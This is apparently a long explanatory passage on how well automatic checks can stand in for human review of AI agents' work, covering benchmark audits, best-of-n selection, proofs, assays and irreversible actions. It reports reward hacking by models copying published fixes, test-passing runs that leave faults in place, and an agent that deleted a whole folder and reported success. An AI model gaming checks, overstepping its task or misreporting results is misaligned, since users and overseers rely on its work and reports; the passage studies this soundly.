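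OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It later audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents with access to each project then investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision and labeled 200 as broken. Five engineers per task, working separately, labeled 249 as broken. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and withdrew its recommendation.

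This time, some of the tests were too lenient. The engineers' most common complaint was low coverage, which lets an incomplete fix pass and which they reported in 9.4% of all tasks. The agents' review found it in 4.1%. Over eight months, leading models had gone from passing 23.3% of the tasks to passing 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80% of all tasks, then it fails only 20%, so at least 10% of all tasks are broken but passed. On those, the model may have written an incomplete fix that weak tests let through, or guessed or remembered a detail that the request left out.

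A user's own tests could be better than a benchmark's. Most benchmark tests come from old pull requests, where a developer wrote them to check one particular solution. The shop's developer can write a test that places an order and checks the total charged, which any correct patch would pass. But she is unlikely to check her test as carefully as SWE-bench Verified checked its tests. It had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept only 500.

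### Can an agent pass without doing the work?

A patch can also pass because the agent found a way around the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the scoring's designers did not intend.

In METR's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet several times found the human developers' finished solution online, since both projects are public. METR excluded those runs, then checked every other run on the same issues by hand and found a few more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The company's current ranking of coding agents, *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, has a separate section on reward hacking next to the scores.

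Copying a finished fix spoils the measurement, but it would do a user little harm, because the copied fix works. A run that passes the tests but leaves the fault in place is more dangerous, because the user gets a broken program along with a record of passed tests. In 2025, METR looked for patches written around particular test cases and found none, as one would expect, since the agent never saw the tests.

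How often this happens depends partly on what one counts, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR still has people confirm the runs its programs flag.

Best-of-n selection makes a rare trick more common among the delivered runs. Suppose an agent can't solve a certain task honestly but gets past the tests by a trick in 2% of its runs. A single run will fool the user 2% of the time. With 20 runs, there is a 33% chance that at least one uses the trick, and the tests will then reject the failed runs and deliver one that used it. No agent has to intend this increase, because it comes from selecting whatever passes, which is also how best-of-n finds rare successes.

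### Why is the winner usually overrated?

Verifiers that give a score have a related weakness, even with an agent that never looks for tricks. Suppose that a run's score is the sum of its true quality and an error, and that both follow bell curves centered on zero. The average quality of runs with a given score is then

expected quality = score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

where V is the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread. If quality and error vary equally, half of any score above the average is error. The best of ten runs will have a score of about 2.2, in units of the standard deviation of quality, but a true quality of only 1.1. With 100 runs the figures are 3.5 and 1.8. The winner is overrated by more as the number of runs grows, because choosing the highest score selects for lucky errors as well as for quality.

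The winner still gets better, and more runs do harm only if the verifier's largest errors are on bad runs. For example, an agent might be right half the time, and 1% of its runs might be polished failures that get the top score from a verifier that ranks everything else correctly. The system then delivers a correct run if at least one of the n runs is correct and none is a polished failure, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.49^n. That is 50% for one run and 93% for six, but just over 60% for 50, because by then there is a 39% chance that at least one of them is a polished failure.

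*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in simulated robot arms. A model steers the arms by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Every few steps, it proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator predicts the result of each one and scores it for progress and safety, and the arm carries out the highest-scoring sequence. The researchers deliberately added errors to the predictions and used an accurate simulator to measure how good the chosen movements really were.

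In one task, the arm had to place a red apple while the simulator's object positions were off by about ten centimeters. As the number of candidate movements rose from 5 to 50, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose but their true score fell. The arm successfully handed over a soda can in five of ten trials with 5 candidates, but in only one of ten with 75. In a task with a banana and a different simulator error, it broke a safety rule in four of ten trials with 5 candidates and eight of ten with 50.

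The researchers picked these examples because they show the effect strongly, and ten trials is a small sample. Over all 60 tasks, more candidates helped a little. The arm finished the task safely in 43.8% of trials with one candidate and 47.0% with 75 candidates and a faulty simulator. The accurate simulator raised this to 49.8%, so the faulty ones produced about half as much improvement. They were less effective at preventing safety violations, which fell from 10.3% of trials to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for the accurate simulator.

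A stricter cutoff would not have prevented the harm. In one analysis, the researchers allowed only movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe, but the number of chosen movements that actually broke a rule rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. With more candidates, one more often looked safe and productive only because the prediction was wrong.

A coding system usually chooses once, at the end of a run, so it has fewer chances to choose wrongly than an arm that chooses every few steps. But its verifier can also have blind spots, and picking the best-looking candidate can select one that only looks good because of them.

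### Do better agents fool the same tests more often?

As agents improve, a fixed set of tests accepts a larger share of their wrong programs. Iyengar measured this for 17 models on HumanEval, using the larger set of tests to identify the wrong programs. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The rank correlation between a model's ability and this false-accept rate was 0.97. It was 0.95 for ten models on MBPP, another set of Python exercises.

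This probably happens because a weak model's wrong programs crash or give nonsense on the first ordinary input. A strong model's wrong programs tend to work on ordinary inputs and fail on a rare one, such as an empty list, which a short set of tests is likely to leave out.

Whether the user is worse off depends on what the stronger model works on. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. A weak model that is right 10% of the time, with a false-accept rate of 1.5%, has a precision of 88%. A strong model that is right 90% of the time has a precision of 97%, even with a false-accept rate of 31%. But people give better models harder tasks. On tasks that the strong model solves only half the time, its precision falls to 76% if the false-accept rate stays at 31%. The weak model, on tasks that it solves half the time, would have a precision of 98.5%.

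These are all short exercises, so the 31% figure shouldn't be applied to long agent runs. For anyone who plans to stop reading an agent's work, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. A test suite that was good enough for last year's agent and tasks may be too weak for a better agent on harder tasks, and this can't be detected from the record of passes.

### How much do better checks help?

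The easiest remedy is to hide the tests from the agent, because it can't tailor its patch to a test it has never seen. METR's inspection in 2025 supports this. The shop's developer could keep her acceptance tests out of the copy of the code that the agent works on. Hiding the tests doesn't stop an agent from copying a published fix, though, and it doesn't make the tests check anything they missed before. All four patches that passed the hidden tests in METR's study needed more work.

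Adding tests can catch wrong behavior that the original tests miss. Using a larger test set for HumanEval, Iyengar found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs had passed the original tests. Writing more tests takes effort, but a project can reuse them to check every later patch. Language models can help look for gaps in the tests. OpenAI found it easier to detect flaws in benchmarks with agents that run the tests and study failed attempts, although its engineers reported low test coverage more than twice as often as the agents did.

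When a verifier gives scores, the user can also adjust the cutoff for accepting an answer. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on answers to mathematics problems from two Llama models. With the same cutoff for both, 16 of the reward models accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. When he set the cutoff separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did, as would be expected by chance. A pass-or-fail test has no cutoff to adjust, so the only remedy is to improve the test itself.

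Khattar and colleagues also had the system pick a movement at random, with higher-scoring movements more likely, instead of always taking the one with the highest score. With 75 candidates, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for one kind of simulator error and from 47.8% to 52.2% for another, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% for errors in position. The best amount of randomness differed between the three kinds of error. They also changed the relative weight of safety and progress in the score. On the tasks that involved simulated human hands, safe completion with 75 candidates went from 70% to 86%. Across the other tasks the new weights made little difference, and for one kind of error they made both safety and completion worse.

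None of these adjustments adds requirements beyond what the verifier already measures, but written criteria like those in FrontierCode can. To test the criteria for every task, the developer tried to get a deliberately bad solution accepted, then wrote a valid but unusual one to see whether the checks would wrongly reject it. Cognition's AI agent, Devin, looked for further ways to cheat. Lu and colleagues at Cognition report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but the announcement applies the number to false positives in one place and to all misclassifications in another, so exactly what improved is unclear. Some of the criteria also rely on a language model's judgment, which can be wrong.

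The larger obstacle is the work of writing such criteria. Each FrontierCode task required 40 hours, far longer than it takes to read a patch for an ordinary bug, so nobody would write them to avoid reviewing one patch. But many of the criteria can apply to every patch a project receives, such as its formatting rules, its limits on the size of a change, and the check that new tests fail on the old code. Somebody who understands the request has to write the rest, such as what counts as fixing every instance of a particular bug.

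## Which kinds of work have a good enough verifier?

Software comes with better automatic checks than most work, and even there somebody has to write part of the check for each request. Mathematical proofs do better, and most office documents do much worse. Four tests help to decide whether a check could take over from a reviewer in a given field:

1. The check measures what the user wants.
2. It rarely accepts wrong work.
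3. It takes much less effort than doing the work, including the effort of preparing the check.
4. It gives an answer quickly.

A check that fails any of these tests can't replace a reviewer, though it may still help one. The first two tests are separate because a check can be very accurate about the wrong thing. For example, a spelling checker that catches every mistake doesn't help decide whether a letter will persuade anyone. The second test is harder to pass when the agent is seldom right.

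The effort per task depends on how often the user can reuse the check. If the check takes S hours to prepare and serves m tasks, and checking one run takes c hours, then a task with n runs needs S/m + nc hours. FrontierCode's 40 hours of preparation would add only 2.4 minutes per patch if spread over a thousand patches. Speed matters most when runs happen one after another. A check that takes a week allows about fifty attempts a year, unless the user can test many runs at once.

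Multiplying large tables of numbers has a check that passes all four tests. With the school method, multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a faster way to check the result. The user draws a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the two original tables in turn, multiplies the same list by the claimed product, and compares the two answers. If the product is wrong, the answers differ at least half the time. With twenty random lists, a wrong product passes less than once in a million times, and the checks take only about 60 million multiplications. Unlike a panel of LLM judges, the twenty checks don't share their errors, because each list is drawn independently.

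### Does AI learn whatever is easy to check?

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the best-known account of this difference between doing and checking in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law* (2025). Some tasks, such as Sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve. Others are harder to verify than to solve. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay, says that checking every fact in an article can take longer than writing it, and that a scientific hypothesis that takes a minute to propose may take years to test.

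According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: it has an objectively right answer, an answer can be checked in seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result of the check correlates closely with the answer's true quality, and the check can rank answers by how good they are.

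Reinforcement learning offers a plausible mechanism for the law. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a check scores the attempts, and the training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Without a reliable score, the training has little information about which attempts were good.

The evidence fits the law loosely. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. But AI companies also targeted those fields, so the speedup could come from their focus as well as from the automatic checks. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no clear speedup, although a program scores its machine-learning tasks too. Epoch AI suggests that models have had less training on the test's format, in which they work without outside tools. If that explanation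 is right, an easy check helps only where someone uses it for training. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could have missed a change.

Results from everyday work are similar. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. The internal tasks also require more knowledge of the company, so neither finding isolates the effect of verifiability.

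The prediction that AI will solve every easily checked task is hard to refute. All eleven agents in the security benchmark failed on the same 20 tasks, even though a program could score each one. But someone defending the prediction can always reply that a later model will succeed or that the tasks aren't solvable.

The more important limitation for a user is that Wei's law concerns training. *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes two situations described as "verifiable". In the first, the user can check answers to the problem at hand, as with a coding task that comes with its own tests. In the second, a trainer has an answer key for a collection of related problems, such as old mathematics competition problems. The key helps train a model, but a user with a new problem has no key, so best-of-n selection has no way to choose among the model's answers.

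A verifier also needs to be more accurate to replace a reviewer than to train a model. If one in ten of the answers rewarded in training is wrong, the model can still improve by learning from the other nine, but a wrong answer that is delivered can harm the person who relies on it. AI may therefore become good at a kind of work whose checks are still too weak to replace a reviewer.

### What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

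Formal proof has the strongest verifier. A mathematician can write a statement and its proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, or have a search program or an AI model supply the proof. Lean turns the proof into a long chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

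A proof checker's false-accept rate for a given formal statement is close to zero, so a user can let an agent try thousands of times without worrying that a wrong proof will pass by luck. The remaining risk is a bug in the checker's kernel, which thousands of attempts might eventually hit. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a set of slides from a project that collects test problems for automatic provers, recommends relying on a weak system that handles only small steps, because it is easier to trust. The slides also suggest having several systems check one another's proofs, so that they are either all right or all wrong.

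TPTP calls a verifier complete if it finds every fault and sound if every fault it reports is real, and rates completeness higher. In the notation for repeated runs, completeness means f = 0 and soundness means t = 1, and the arithmetic also favors completeness.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant, so a person has to confirm that. Placeholders for missing proofs and newly added axioms are easy to detect, because one command lists everything a theorem assumes. The definitions need more care, as a famous result from October 2026 shows.

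The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a logical formula. Each condition names up to three variables and a value for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them has its named value. Trying every combination of values takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed number δ above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest formulas, so the time grows exponentially with n. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it was true.

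*How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the tenet. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, Lean checked the proof. That check let people know the formal theorem was true without following the argument, but someone still had to read the theorem and the definitions behind it.

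A small slip there could have made the theorem worthless. The hypothesis measures a formula by its number of variables, n. Suppose the formal version had instead measured the formula's length in bits. Each variable needs its own name, and n different names take about n × log₂ n bits in total, which is far more than n when n is large. Trying all 2^n combinations would then already count as faster than exponential in the formula's length. Such a theorem would be easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof, but it would have no bearing on the real hypothesis.

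A careless definition of a "step" would cause a similar problem. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that a machine able to multiply numbers of any size in one step could solve 3-SAT in far less than exponential time, because a single multiplication could do a huge amount of work. Checking the definitions for such mistakes takes expertise, but they are usually much shorter than the proof.

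Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the refutation. A proof that experts can follow also confirms that the result holds for the problem they had in mind. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation, and an internal Claude model had found its core algorithm without human input.

Programmers can also use Lean to prove things about ordinary software, but they have to write the formal statement themselves. A developer at an online shop might write "no order is charged for shipping more than once", and an agent might deliver a program with a proof that it obeys this rule. If the company meant to charge shipping twice when an order comes in two parcels from two warehouses, the program would be wrong despite the proof. A formal proof removes almost all doubt that the program satisfies the statement, so the remaining review is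 about what the statement should say.

### How reliable is a measured improvement?

The aim of some tasks is to improve a number, such as by shortening a running time. The measurement is then close to the goal itself, and it can rank good runs as well as reject bad ones.

Current agents do very well at this work. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes a test in which agents had up to 12 hours to modify working scientific programs before hidden tests scored the result. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the expert solutions on 86 of 100 tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7 also did so on some tasks. METR (2026) used a task of the same type in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5: a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time.

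A program can be fast because it gives wrong answers, so the user needs to check correctness as well as speed. Correctness is easier to check for an optimisation than for a bug fix, because the old program already works and a script can compare its outputs with the new version's on thousands of inputs. If no new version passes, the script can keep the old one, so abstaining does little harm. The comparison can miss errors on inputs that nobody generated, and scientific programs need a rule for how much rounding error to allow.

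Picking the fastest of many versions also overrates the winner. Suppose that an agent writes 20 versions that are all equally fast, and that each timing has a random error of about 2%. The best of the 20 will appear, on average, 3.7% faster than it is. To correct this, the script can time the winner several more times and use only the new measurements. The new timings have fresh random errors, whereas an LLM judge that gave a wrong answer a high score the first time will probably do so again.

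Repeated timing can't correct a bad choice of what to measure. If the shop's developer times the checkout with one item in the basket, the winning version may be slow for customers who buy fifty. For new algorithms, a proof can sometimes avoid this problem by establishing how the number of steps grows for every input, and Lean can check the proof.

### Can a laboratory experiment choose the winner?

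In biology, an experiment can establish for certain whether a newly designed protein works, but a program can't. An assay is a laboratory test that measures one property of a sample, such as whether a protein attaches to a chosen target molecule. Many drugs must attach to their target before they can have any other effect.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes such a test. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, reasoned and wrote code to design proteins, a task usually done by specialized biology models. Specialized models still helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. In the laboratory, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), UA.News's summary of a Nature report.

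An 11% success rate may be high enough if an assay checks the designs, though it would make an unchecked agent useless. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, the chance that at least one binds would be 90% with 20 designs and 99% with 40. Harder targets will need more. Laboratories can test many designs in parallel, so testing 40 takes about as long as testing one.

The 11% is the share of designs that tested positive in the assay, which can differ from the share that truly bind. Suppose an assay detects 90% of the proteins that bind and gives false positives for 2% of those that don't. If 11% of all designs test positive, about one positive in six is false. Among designs that also tested positive in a second assay with the same error rates, fewer than one in 200 would be false positives, if the two assays' errors were independent. The errors of two different physical methods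 are probably closer to independent than those of two language models, although a protein that sticks to everything might falsely test positive in both assays.

Binding is also only part of what a drug developer wants. A protein can attach to its target and still be unstable, harmful or ineffective. Testing each of these properties takes a separate experiment, and the later ones, in animals and people, are slow and expensive. So a quick assay can replace an expert's opinion about whether a design binds, but not the judgment about whether to develop it.

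### Can one agent check another's work on a computer?

An agent that operates a desktop or a phone leaves traces that a checker can look for. To buy a book, the agent must open a shop, search, order and pay, but a checker only has to find the book on the order page. The agent has already paid by then, so it can't make five attempts at the purchase and keep the best one. Judges given only screenshots of the run can't detect anything that wasn't on the screen, such as a changed setting or a file in another folder.

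Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a verifier called VAGEN that can go and look. It is itself an agent, with access to the machine in the state the first agent left it, and it works in three stages:

1. It compares the task with the final screenshot and a summary of what the first agent did. The summary leaves out the first agent's plans and explanations, which may be mistaken.
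2. If that doesn't settle the matter, it opens earlier screenshots.
3. If the answer is still unclear, it runs commands or operates programs to inspect files and settings.

It stops as soon as it has enough evidence. The researchers tested it on two agents' runs of 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld-Verified benchmark and had people judge which runs had succeeded. The shares of correct runs and the false-accept rates in this table are calculated from the published scores.

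| Agent | Correct runs | VAGEN's accuracy | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 65% | 92.9% | 95.2% | about 11% | 94.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | about 30% | 93.4% | 90.1% | about 5% | 88.5% |

The best competing method, ProRe, reached accuracies of 87.3% and 88.4%. VAGEN's false-accept rate was higher for the stronger agent, just as better models' wrong answers pass more often in programming exercises. But each agent had only about a dozen wrongly accepted runs, so chance could explain some of the difference.

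VAGEN's accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only 83.1% when measured against the benchmark's own test scripts, but many of the apparent errors were cases where the scripts had wrongly rejected successful runs. The scripts gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a success rate of 55.9%, nine points below the rate that the human judgments imply. An agent that inspects the machine can therefore be a better check than a script written in advance.

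Cui and colleagues report that VAGEN judged 83.1% of runs correctly, while the agent succeeded in 55.9%, and take this as evidence that checking is easier than doing. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a verdict can only be pass or fail. A judge that approved every run without examining it would have been right 55.9% of the time by the same scripts.

Checking a run also takes more than half as many steps as carrying it out. On desktop tasks, VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps to check a run, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 28.5 to complete one. On phones, the averages were 16.5 and 23.6. Without the tools for inspecting the machine, VAGEN needed only 6.4 steps, but its accuracy, measured against the scripts, fell from 83.1% to 78.5%.

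In best-of-n selection, VAGEN achieved with five runs what rival verifiers achieved with eight, but counting the steps spent on checking removes most of that saving compared with judges that only read the screenshots. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's averages, five runs with five checks take about 230 steps, while eight runs take 228 before any checking. VAGEN still saves steps compared with ProRe, which also inspects the machine and took about 25 steps per check.

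The larger gain came from training. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 22.4% of the tasks at first, 30.5% after training with ProRe's verdicts as the score, and 34.3% after training with VAGEN's. This is the case Wei's law describes, in which a check is useful for training but still approves too many wrong runs for the work to be delivered without human review. The selection method also picks a run at random when VAGEN rejects them all, instead of abstaining.

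### Do automated graders agree with experts about documents?

Much professional work ends in a document, such as a legal memo, a budget or a care plan. An expert usually has to judge the document, because there is no equivalent of an order page to show whether the task succeeded. An automated grader therefore has to predict the expert's opinion.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested an automated grader against human experts on professional work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations supplied tasks from their own jobs, and other professionals compared the models' documents with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The automated grader agreed with the experts about 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time.

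The grader comes close to matching the experts, but the experts often disagree with one another. If a grader accepted 66% of the good documents and 34% of the bad ones, it would raise the share of good documents from 50% to 66%. An expert who accepted 71% of the good documents and 29% of the bad ones would raise it to 71%, which is also far below 99%.

A verifier only has to match the reviewer it replaces, but it would be too generous to call the grader nearly good enough on that basis. Choosing the better of two documents differs from approving one for use, where a reviewer mainly looks for errors that could do harm. A reviewer at a law firm also knows the client, which an outside expert in a blind comparison doesn't. Some of the disagreement isn't error, because two good accountants can prefer different layouts. The 2025 figures are also old, and better models probably make better graders.

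Parts of a document are easier to check than the whole. A program can confirm that the figures in a budget add up or that a cited law exists. Checking whether the law supports the argument is harder. As in Wei's example of the article, checking may take as long as writing if a reviewer has to trace every claim to its source.

Stronger agents haven't made this kind of review unnecessary. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for its employees. An organization with such a standard can at least recognize work that falls short of it, but so far it relies on its staff to do so.

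### How do models do at research judgment?

Checks are weakest for choosing a research question or judging whether an argument is good. A choice may take years to show results, and even then nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out. Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks of this kind in METR's November evaluations.

Models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two verdicts are compatible if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that a researcher would choose to run. The people who set the standard also applied it, so the only verifier for this task was human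 review.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the same material as in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which included the collection from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The collection covers questions that have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, but on which people can still make progress by argument. Its subjects include ethics, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety.

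Each item pairs a short text that defends a position with a critique of it. Experts scored 951 critiques from 0 to 1 on several scales, such as how central the attacked point is to the position and how well the attack succeeds, and then gave each critique an overall score. A short item took them about 5 to 15 minutes. When two experts differed widely, they discussed the item, and either could add a revised rating.

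One position is that a moral conclusion can be derived from facts alone. In its example, Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only states a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes. They gave between 0.95 and 1 to a better critique, which locates the moral claim in the second premise, since saying that all her beliefs are true endorses her moral ones too. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 because it matched the critique to a familiar type of objection without checking whether the objection applied.

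The researchers compared the models' scores with those of one person, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly every critique. When a model ranked two critiques of the same position in the opposite order to Cooper, it received a penalty equal to the difference between Cooper's scores. The average penalty was 0.173 for random scores, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.080 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's penalty was a little less than half that of random scores.

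The experts don't always agree either. Four of them rated a critique of approval voting, in which voters can support as many candidates as they like. Their scores for how well the critique succeeded ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. Those who thought it more successful tended to think the point it attacked was less central. If that is typical, experts can agree on how much an objection matters while disagreeing about why, and a grader can aim to match their overall scores.

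### Will rubrics and better judges make more work checkable?

Optimists can point out that people have made work checkable before, by writing answer keys for competition mathematics and tests for code. A rubric, which lists criteria and explains how to score each one, might do the same for a memo or a research plan. Cooper and colleagues argue that experts who can't agree on whether a moral theory is right can still agree on whether an objection to it is sound, especially when they see the objection in context and score its aspects separately. *Rethinking verifiability* adds that an agent can create checks for parts of a problem as it works, even if nobody can check the whole.

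Judges are improving too. Newer and larger models generally judged the philosophical critiques better than older and smaller ones from the same company, although nobody is known to have trained them to do this. Examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of their mistakes.

Sceptics can point out that, in the same experiments, letting a model think at length before answering made little difference to how well it judged arguments, although it has brought large gains in mathematics and code. Claude Opus 4.1's penalty went from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, both within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that companies train this kind of thinking on problems with checkable answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over. They also warn that a model could score well by noticing style, because most of the researchers'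 own long critiques are good and many of the model-written ones are weak. Agents could easily fool a judge that relied on style once they learned to write in the style it rewards.

A rubric also still requires human judgment, but some of it happens earlier, when the rubric is written. Two experts would write different rubrics for the same memo, and somebody has to choose between them. That effort is worthwhile for recurring work, such as a hundred similar budgets, but hardly for a single research plan. And a rubric can't help anyone find out sooner whether a research direction is fruitful.

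Faisal notes that METR's new suite has too few judgment tasks to predict how fast models will improve on them, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. On present evidence, rubrics are most likely to help with documents whose requirements an expert can list in advance, and least likely to help when the expert recognizes good work only on seeing it or when its quality becomes clear only later. Even in those cases, a judge that ranks arguments as well as a person could be valuable in helping a researcher with fifty ideas choose which five to read first.

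The table compares the fields as they stand at the end of 2026, with ordinary software tests included for reference.

| Field and check | Measures what the user wants | Rarely accepts wrong work | Much cheaper than doing the work | Answers quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof, checked by Lean | Yes, once a person has confirmed the statement | Yes | Yes, if the proof is already in formal language | Yes |
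| Measured optimisation | Yes, if the test conditions resemble real use | Yes, with repeated timing and a separate check of the outputs | Yes | Usually |
| Laboratory assays | Only the property measured | Often, after a second kind of assay | Varies with the experiment | No, but many samples can share the wait |
| Software tests | Behavior, but little about quality | Varies widely | Yes, if reused | Yes |
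| Computer use, checked by VAGEN | Mostly | No, about 5–11% of wrong runs pass | No, about 60–70% as many steps | Fairly |
| Professional documents, checked by automated graders | Partly, and experts disagree | No | Yes for grading, often no for tracing every claim | Yes |
| Research judgment, checked by LLM judges | Uncertain | No | Yes | Yes for an opinion, no for the real outcome |

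## When can a task not simply be attempted several times?

Best-of-n selection works only when the user can discard the runs that aren't selected. The shop's developer can delete the four patches that the script doesn't pick, without lasting effects. But if the developer asks a personal agent to buy a label printer and email the supplier about delivery, five complete runs would buy five printers and send five emails. Even a faultless verifier could identify the right order only after all five had been placed.

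### Which actions can an agent take back?

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) lists deleted records, submitted forms, sent messages and committed payments as actions whose effects can last whatever the agent does next. Making a mistake in such an action early on also limits what later steps can correct. Physical and medical actions often have lasting effects too. A doctor can compare ten draft prescriptions before choosing one, but can't give a patient all ten drugs and keep only the effects of the best one.

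*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are. Some change nothing, some have an exact inverse, some can only be compensated for at a cost (such as paying to return a purchase), and some have no remedy. A better model may take fewer wrong actions, but it can't make an action it has already taken easier to reverse. That requires other tools, such as a cancellation function or a workflow that postpones irreversible steps. If 90% of the actions in a 30-step run change nothing or can be reversed exactly, about three can't be fully undone, and five runs would leave about fifteen such actions.

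Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classified 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 in the most reversible class, which covers tools that only read, and 115 (21%) in the least reversible class, which includes any tool meant to deliver content to outsiders. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he agreed with 75 and moved 67 to a less reversible class.

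By their definition, an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state and the authority to write it back, and if no outsider has seen or used the changed version. A backup supplies only the record, and restoring it can do new damage. In one test, restoring a saved file erased what someone else had since added. In another, deleting a database table the agent had created also deleted a row added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have missed the loss.

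Agents don't reliably pause before such actions. In a test from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instruction began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all, including the archive it had just made, and reported success. In another case, a $5 million transfer failed only because the account didn't hold enough money.

### Can the agent choose before it commits?

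Many tasks have only a few irreversible steps, and the agent can often leave those until last. For example, five runs could each search for printers, fill a basket, draft an email, and stop before paying or sending anything. The verifier would pick one basket and one draft and discard the rest, and the agent would then pay and send the email once.

The verifier has less evidence in this arrangement, because it judges a basket instead of a completed order. The arrangement also fails if the agent needs information that only a real action can produce. For example, if the choice of printer depends on the supplier's answer, the agent has to send a real email during the run.

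An agent can also compare plans before it acts. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) describes an agent that tries out sequences of tool calls in a simulated environment, then selects one to carry out. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, tested a simpler method that uses a single plan. A language model checks whether the tools in the plan exist, their inputs are available and each step's preconditions hold. If it finds a fault, the agent revises the plan before acting.

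With GPT-5.4 on a set of function-calling tasks, this check raised the share of runs without invalid calls from 47% to 94%. With no plan, 69% of runs had no invalid calls, so part of the improvement only undid harm caused by unchecked plans. The final success rate was 94% with or without the check, because agents usually recovered from invalid calls. A plan with no invalid calls can still do the wrong thing, such as buying the wrong printer.

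The benefit disappeared on 164 airline and retail tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer. There the check changed the share of fully valid runs by 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error, and added about 40,700 tokens and three minutes per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that the customer's answers make early plans out of date, but they didn't test this.

### Does it help to choose each step?

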